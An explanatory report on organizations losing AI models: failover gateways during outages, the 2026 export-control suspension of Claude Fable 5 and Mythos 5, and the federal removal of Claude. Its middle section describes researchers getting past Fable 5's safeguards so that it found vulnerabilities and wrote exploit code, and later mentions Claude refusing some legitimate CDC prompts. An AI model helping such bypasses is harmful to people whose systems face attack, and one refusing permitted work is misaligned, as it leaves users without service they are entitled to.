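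Two suppliers can also fail together without sharing any equipment. Heavy demand and engineers' changes, which can cause outages, both tend to come during working hours. If all 44 hours of each supplier's annual downtime fell within a working year of 2,000 hours, each would be down for 2.2% of that time, and by chance alone both would be down at once for nearly an hour a year.

An insurer may not know which row of the table applies to it, but it can keep its own record of when each supplier fails. It can also choose a different kind of fallback. Notebookcheck recommends a model that runs on the user's own hardware. Such a model is weaker than the large cloud models but does not need an internet connection.

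### How failover works

The insurer can automate the switch with a small program, often called a gateway, that sits between the claims software and the suppliers. To detect a problem, the gateway checks its own requests and counts a failure whenever the model returns an error, takes longer than, say, 30 seconds, or returns a label the claims software does not accept. A status page is too slow for this, since OpenAI posted its notice on September 3 about 15 minutes after the routing error began.

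Some requests still succeed during most outages, so the gateway needs a threshold for switching. The desk sends about 75 claims an hour, or ten every eight minutes. Suppose the gateway switches when at least three of the last ten have failed. If 0.5% of requests normally fail, about one set of ten in 70,000 would trigger a false alarm. At the 35% error rate of June 2025, about three sets in four would trigger the switch. A lower threshold would catch the outage sooner but cause more needless switches.

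Before switching, the gateway can retry a failed request. If 35% of requests fail at random, only 4% of claims will fail three times in a row. Retrying doesn't help when the service is completely down, and it can overload a supplier that is already in trouble. If every customer's program makes three extra attempts, the supplier may receive up to four times its usual traffic. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* reports that during an earlier outage, which began with a database failure, engineers suspected that users' retries were adding to the load. Programmers therefore make each wait longer than the last and add a random delay, so that thousands of programs don't all retry in the same second. They also install a circuit breaker, which stops all requests to a failing service for a few minutes and then lets one through as a test.

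Agents need more care when retrying requests, because a garage booking may have succeeded even though the confirmation got lost, and a second attempt would book the car in twice. The usual remedy is to give each booking a unique reference number, so the garage's system can recognize a repeat and ignore it.

Next the gateway picks a substitute. Another model from the same supplier is the easiest, because the contract and credentials already cover it. On September 3, the gateway could have switched to Haiku, but not to any of the seven models on Anthropic's list. Using the same supplier in another region is also convenient. xAI's European interface, for example, was still available to customers whose data protection rules allowed it. Switching to a different supplier protects against more kinds of failure but requires the most preparation, because that supplier's model needs its own instructions,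 tests and permissions.

The gateway should record which model produced each answer, which instructions it used and when. A 93-minute failure affects about 116 of the desk's claims. If staff later find that the substitute model referred too many of them to the fraud team, they can use the record to pull out and recheck those 116 instead of searching the whole day's 600.

The gateway can reject some errors immediately, such as a repair estimate of zero. Other mistakes look normal, so while the substitute is in use, a handler has to read a sample of its work. The desk can also decide in advance which tasks the substitute may not do. For example, it might let the substitute sort claims but have handlers write the letters to injured people.

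Finally, the gateway needs a rule for when to switch back to the preferred model. On July 23 OpenAI's services recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but the infrastructure provider's automatic defenses against attacks then caused a second wave of failures that lasted until 2:26 p.m. A gateway that switched back after one successful request would have had to switch away again. Waiting for half an hour of normal results avoids some of these repeat switches, but it means using the second-best model for longer.

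Suppliers also struggle with these mechanisms. OpenAI's list of improvements after an outage in July 2026 included automatic failover, retries and circuit breakers, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*.

Ticong suggests testing the arrangement by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Employees should then be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their instructions or waiting for an engineer.

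### What users did

Duke IT's *AI* (2026) is Duke University's hour-by-hour record of the September 3 outages. Staff confirmed the problem with OpenAI's services at 15:11 UTC, less than half an hour after the routing error began. They told users that the fault was not specific to Duke and that nobody could say when it would end. At 15:29 they added that Claude was also having trouble, two hours after Anthropic had first reported it. Someone who switched to Claude after the first notice could have spent 18 minutes wondering whether the problem was on their end.

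In its notices, Duke referred people with questions to the service desk and did not suggest another model. It listed ChatGPT Edu and the university's own DukeGPT as affected services. The office closed the incident at 18:33, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had declared it over. This was a reasonable response to an outage of a few hours, since the university mainly needed to stop people from looking for faults in their own computers.

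Rowe (2026) described Claude's intermittent outages that March from a single user's point of view. Rowe switched to Gemini each time and got the necessary work done, but lost the context built up with Claude and had to adjust to a different model. Rowe found the uncertainty worse than the switch. When Rowe reached Claude's usage limit, Rowe knew when access would return and could do other work until then. During the outages, Rowe could not tell whether to wait or start again in Gemini.

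A simple rule for that choice is to wait as long as switching would take, and then switch. If moving to another model takes 30 minutes of work, the user waits 30 minutes before moving. If the outage ends sooner, the user has lost less time than switching would have taken. If it lasts seven hours, the user has lost an hour, twice as much as by switching at the start. An organization can work out its own waiting time beforehand and write it into the fallback plan, so that 30 people on a claims desk do not each have to guess.

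## The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although both were working normally. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone for 19 days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

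Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of one model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic limited it to Project Glasswing, a program for a small group of organizations that use it to defend their systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block attempts to find or exploit such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates.

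| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| June 26 | Still suspended | Government approves its return to some US organizations |
| June 30 | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Access returns | Access returns |

### The night of June 12

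The trouble started on Thursday evening, June 11, when Amazon told government officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

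Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement applied "until further notice".

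Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m. (IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026), but some users still had access after that. Willison logged the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The model replied just before 9:58 and returned an error at 9:59.

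That user lost the model 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. Anthropic also had to read the order and decide how to comply in that time, so the technical work may have taken much less. Anyone who saw the status notice as soon as it appeared had 69 minutes' warning. The loss came on Friday night in New York and at about three on Saturday morning in London, so it interrupted less office work than it would have on a Tuesday morning.

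### Why an order about foreign nationals removed the models for everyone

US export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. That includes a Canadian engineer working in Ohio but not an American on holiday in Spain. An email address, payment card or internet connection does not reveal a customer's status. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once.

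Business customers made the problem harder. When the insurer's claims program sends a form to a model, the request identifies the insurer's account but not the handler who will read the answer. If one of the 30 handlers is a foreign national, the insurer may have given that person access without Anthropic knowing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the restriction could apply to internal tools and agents that pass requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff.

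Anthropic could perhaps have built a service for Americans who proved their status, but not for a mass-market product in one evening. Each mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so switching the models off for everyone was the safe choice.

The government made its first concession on June 26, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then only had to know which organizations were on the list, instead of checking individuals. This suited Mythos 5, which had few customers, but would have been little use for Fable 5.

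### The dispute over the safeguards

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had issued the order "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware reported his account in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

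The worry behind the order was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a large enough hole in Fable 5's safeguards would give the public abilities Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that administration officials believed this had happened. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further concern about access from China, but Nolan noted that the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the concern about China with the company.

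Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask.

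The published evidence favors Anthropic on this technical point. If Haiku could do the same work, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had much to gain from the result. But it also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government because, according to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pointed to CAISI when Congress asked who had assessed the model's risks.

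There was still a case for a short pause. On June 12 officials could not know whether the bypass would lead to a wider one, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had also spent months describing Mythos as dangerous. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

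Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) accused Anthropic of contradicting itself by calling the model uniquely dangerous and the jailbreak trivial. Both claims can be true if the jailbreak unlocked only the easiest of the blocked tasks. A pause to check whether it did would have been easier to defend if the order had specified what Anthropic had to prove and by when.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and had received only a demand to remove Fable 5, with no details. Officials said the company had dismissed their concerns. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to fix it, which would explain much of the disagreement. The two sides already had little trust in each other, since the government had barred its own agencies from using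 Anthropic's products.

### Export controls as a means of withdrawal

Governments use export controls to keep weapons, advanced chips and other sensitive technology from particular countries or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that certain exports now need a license. The bureau does not have to consult the public first, and the requirement applies immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

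Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order could also apply to people inside the United States because, under a separate rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country.

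It is unclear whether using a model over the internet is legally an export. A user in London sends a question and receives text, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the supplier's computers. Mayer Brown noted that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

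One argument for the government is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a weakness in this argument. The deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can recover the original source code from it with a lot of work. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation may not make sharing a model's answers one either.

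Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. But this argument would justify blocking only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as a recipe or a summary of a garage report. To justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

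Even if remote access counts as an export, the order's worldwide scope is hard to explain. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreigner. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the government probably used the only legal tool it had ready, without setting out to cut off Europe. That seems more plausible than a deliberate attack on allies, especially since Americans lost the models too.

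No court ruled on the suspension. Legion, a US legal software company, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that such letters, unlike license applications, do not need review by other departments. Kessler added that companies now know BIS can limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

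Requiring previews of new models could make sudden withdrawals rarer. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. If officials object at that stage, customers have to wait for a new model, which is easier than losing one they have already built into their work.

### What customers experienced

Willison's error message said that Fable 5 was unavailable and told the user to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Its code was 404 ("not found"), so a well-designed gateway would have switched models immediately instead of retrying.

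Customers who bought Fable 5 through another company also lost access. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud business told customers that it was revoking access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day in Copilot, its coding assistant, which offers models from several suppliers. Both companies told customers that Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models still worked.

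Opus 4.8 was a good fallback for most people because they had been using it, or something like it, the week before. It did have brief periods of errors. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists eight minutes of errors beginning at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another 42 minutes on June 17. A rush of displaced users could have caused the first errors, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 22 minutes of similar errors on June 8, the day before Fable 5 came out.

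Some companies first had to find out whether they were using Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that some software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. The insurer's claims program might therefore have moved to Fable 5 on June 9 without anyone at the insurer choosing it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for software that switches models this way, and to check their customer contracts and testing rules before sending the work to Opus 4.8.

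Legion, whose developers include Canadians working in Canada, described the greatest harm. It told the court that it had instantly lost the tool at the center of its development work. It called the damage "existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had a reason to put the point strongly, because it needed to show serious harm to win a court order. It mainly argued that a firm that loses the best model for a few weeks may fall behind its rivals. But its rivals had lost Fable 5 too, and Legion could still use the models it had worked with until June 9.

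The suspension is weak evidence about what happens when an organization loses a system it deeply depends on. Fable 5 was three days old, too new for firms to have cut staff or for workers to have lost skills because of it. It was also off by default for business customers in Copilot, whose administrators had to accept 30 days of data retention before turning it on. If the insurer's handlers cleared 20 claims a day with Opus 4.8 on June 8, they could still clear 20 a day with it on June 15.

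Organizations that used Mythos to search for weaknesses in critical systems may have been more dependent. Selected partners had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April, and Opus 4.8 was a poorer substitute for that work. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find such weaknesses. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, but Nolan's report of his remark gives no example of a service that suffered.

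Customers outside the United States could do very little. Only Anthropic could apply for the license, and Mishcon de Reya noted that most AI contracts let the supplier suspend service to comply with regulations. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that European and Asian businesses had no recourse for the full 19 days. Most American customers were no better off, but the organizations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 were all in the United States. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other partners, including foreign ones.

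A week before the order, the US president issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their personnel depend on. Just Security observed that the US government then made Anthropic disable AI systems that allied governments depended on.

### What had changed when the models returned

Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier. A classifier is a smaller AI system that examines requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless because it would otherwise miss disguised attacks. The new version blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more ordinary coding and debugging work.

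When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. If the insurer's programmers send 10,000 harmless requests a day and the share wrongly blocked rises from 1% to 3%, Opus 4.8 would answer 300 of them a day instead of 100. The claims desk would hardly notice, since few garage reports resemble hacking, but the programmers would need to repeat any tests they had run on Fable 5 in June.

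Access also became more complicated. Anthropic restored its own website, coding tools and API first, and customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 during an introductory period, which Anthropic extended to July 12, and then had to buy credits. According to McCann, standard enterprise accounts had no allowance and could not use Fable 5 until they turned credits on. An administrator who expected service to resume automatically on July 1 could have found that the model still did not work.

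Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse and now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic loosened its separate biology filter on August 7. In its tests, this cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. Anthropic promised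 to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed the danger, so a model's behavior may again change with little notice to customers.

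## The US government's removal of Claude from its own agencies

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Claude was working normally and Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it, so it was the user that ended the service, unlike in June, when an export-control order made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Some agencies cut off their staff that evening, while the Pentagon took about seven months.

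The dispute started in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that the people who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon answered that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

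On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. Trump posted the order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. He also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

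The order left agencies unsure how long they had to stop using Claude. Trump told them to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) interpreted the six months as applying only to the Pentagon, while FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* interpreted them as applying to any agency that already used the products. Nearly three weeks later, several agencies still had no formal guidance beyond Trump's post, according to a report in The Hill excerpted by the blog Spiegelstuff.

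### The first days at the civilian agencies

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, acted within hours. It suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools, and began removing the company from its main purchasing catalog. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible and to remove it as a subcontractor.

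The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had given Claude to all its staff in December, FedScoop reported, under a deal that charged each agency $1 for a year. On the evening of the order, an official emailed staff to say the department was disabling Claude. Thousands of employees had a few hours to save their work. An HHS leader told The Hill that people lost chats and coding projects, and that there had been "no spin-down time".

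The email had promised to preserve users' history, so some of that work may have survived on a server, but that would not have helped an employee who needed it on Monday morning and could not open it. That day, HHS told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", two steps that an exit plan would have covered before anyone turned Claude off.

HHS employees could still use ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini, the department's press secretary said, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive*. They could keep drafting and coding with AI, but they had to rebuild whatever existed only in Claude. A week's notice, with instructions for exporting files, would probably have prevented most of the loss.

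Other agencies followed over the next few days. The Treasury announced its withdrawal on Monday, March 2, and had removed the models by the end of the week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3 until it received further guidance. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. Many civilian uses were ordinary office work. For example, Commerce Department employees used Claude to write analytical reports, and Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic, among other vendors, to summarize documents.

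In response to the order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used an Anthropic model. The day after the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, refused a pending request to authorize a Claude model and said that use was "strictly prohibited".

Some agencies waited, reviewing where they used Claude and in some cases leaving it available. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the removal in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026). Waiting turned out well for civilian agencies because a judge blocked the order 27 days after Trump issued it on February 27. They could not have known this would happen, and without the ruling, waiting would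 have left them less time to stop using Claude.

### Why the Pentagon needed longer

The Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. The supplier has to provide a copy of the model, and the government or a contractor installs it on approved computers, so staff cannot switch models by opening a different website. Claude cleared the security requirements in late 2024, before any other company's model, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until about the time of the order, it was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks.

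Two weeks before the order, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that competing models were "just behind" for specialized government work, which would make an abrupt switch harder. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their safeguards for unclassified military use, but the military was not yet using their models for classified work.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was already worried that the software might go down or refuse a task during a fight, according to an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). He recalled taking the concern to Hegseth and described a "whoa moment" when leaders saw how dependent they were on one supplier with no alternative.

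In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The District Court found no evidence that it could. Once a copy of Claude is installed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. By contrast, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening.

A refusal is more plausible, because a supplier can train a model to decline certain tasks wherever it runs. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, under a contract that allowed more uses.

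Because the installed copies would keep running, the Pentagon could phase Claude out slowly even if Anthropic stopped helping. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, but Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful.

#### Maven and the software around the model

The hardest system to change was probably the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir supplies to the military. Analysts use it to sort intelligence and help select targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than as an agent. Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

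A source close to Palantir told the magazine that installing a different model was simple. But Reuters' sources said that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Both accounts can be right, because a new model may be easy to install but work poorly with prompts written for the old one.

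The replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, the head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only "months". Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Saunders also expected the change to be expensive and to reduce productivity, but neither he nor the officials in the Reuters report estimated its cost.

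The US military was using Claude in its operations against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that just starting to move those operations to another system would take more than a month (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The first steps included supplying OpenAI models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

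OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon for classified networks within hours of the order. After a public backlash, it added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted, Scientific American reported. So OpenAI could one day object to some of the same uses Anthropic did.

#### What the staff did

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. The department also ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and to start winding down their use of its products.

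Some staff went back to older tools. One official told Reuters that people were now using Microsoft Excel for some of the searches through large datasets that Claude used to do. This is a fallback in the sense used here, but it is slow. Developers complained that changing suppliers meant losing agents they had built to sift through data. Another senior official sympathized, but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

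Others delayed. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. This is understandable if a settlement seems likely. Suppose a team needs 20 working days to move a workflow and sees an even chance of a settlement before the deadline. Waiting then saves the team ten days' work on average. But if every team waits, they will all ask for security approval in the last few weeks, and the reviewers won't be able to keep up. Any new workflows built with Claude in the meantime will also have to be moved.

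Kahn warned that habits learned with Claude could still mislead users once the new model was running. People who use one model for months learn which of its answers to check. An analyst might know that Claude sometimes confuses two similar place names but rarely gets a date wrong. If the new model has the opposite weakness, the analyst will keep checking the place names and let wrong dates through. Kahn expected this risk to be slightly higher in the early stages, and greatest for the heaviest users, who had built the most around Claude.

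### When the courts let agencies keep Claude

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. A federal district court in California heard the challenge to the first designation, together with the challenge to Trump's order to all agencies. Disputes under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Either designation could keep Claude out of the Pentagon's sensitive systems, so Anthropic needed to defeat both.

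| 2026 | Ruling | Civilian agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California judge blocks Trump's order and the first designation | No longer have to stop | Second designation still applies |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the second designation | No change | Exclusion continues |
| August 27 | California judge finds Trump's order and the first designation unlawful | May use Claude | Second designation still applies |
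| September 25 | D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation, 2 to 1 | No change | Exclusion continues |

The March ruling restored the position of February 27 but did not require anyone to take Claude back. Any agency could still drop a supplier for ordinary, lawful reasons, and the ruling specified that the Pentagon could move to other AI companies. Contractors ended up barred from using Claude in their Pentagon work but free to use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk.

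Before the March ruling, the uncertainty had already led one Anthropic partner to switch from Claude to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with worries about the order.

The D.C. Circuit refused a suspension in April because it did not want judges to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, and it considered the possible financial harm to one company a smaller matter, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had pointed out that Hegseth called Claude a security risk but required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Those positions are inconsistent, though a government could reasonably decide that removing a tool overnight in wartime was riskier than using it for a few more months.

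By September the two courts had reached opposite results on much the same facts. Judge Rita Lin in California concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that Claude's built-in restrictions, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation, gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier.

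On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The case was still open that month. A victory for Anthropic would let the Pentagon buy Claude again but would not put it back into Maven, where it would have to be installed, approved and tested as a new model.

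### Mythos 5 at the National Security Agency

While some officials were removing Claude, others wanted Anthropic's newest models. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports cited by the District Court. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on Mythos. By June, many agencies wanted to use it, but the White House had not told them whether they could, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

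*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 23 that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the designation that the D.C. Circuit had left in force and the September 1 deadline both applied to it.

The export-control order may also have caused the loss, but a loss in only some parts of the NSA fits better with Pentagon offices carrying out the removal one at a time. Anthropic had suspended Mythos 5 for everyone on June 12 and did not get permission to restore it to anyone until June 26. If the whole NSA had reached the model through Anthropic's own service, the whole agency would have lost it on June 12.

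The supply-chain dispute is the better-supported explanation, but the export order may have contributed. Some offices may have used Anthropic's service and lost Mythos 5 on June 12, while others may have kept a copy on the agency's own computers, where Anthropic could not switch it off.

Mythos 5 was only two weeks old by then, so the NSA can't have built much around it, though it may have relied more on the earlier version from April. The loss came while the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, was warning that advanced AI could soon speed up cyberattacks.

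### The last classified systems

In early June, more than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon missed the September 1 deadline.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Stanley had said in March that the move would not start for more than a month. If both were right, Maven changed models sometime between mid-April and about July.

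The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Its account, published in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said that the department had used Claude through Maven to analyze intelligence and had now had to move to other models. That could mean Maven kept some use of Claude until later than Michael suggested, or that the BBC was describing the whole seven months. Michael did not give a date, and the "90%" could refer to systems, users or requests.

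The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), based on the BBC's report, says the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but was delayed because several systems contained it. The article put the delay at about two months, although October 5 is only five weeks after the end of August. Even with the delay, the Pentagon took far less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had said certification might require. Either the department hurried its approvals or much of the work was easier to move than Saunders expected.

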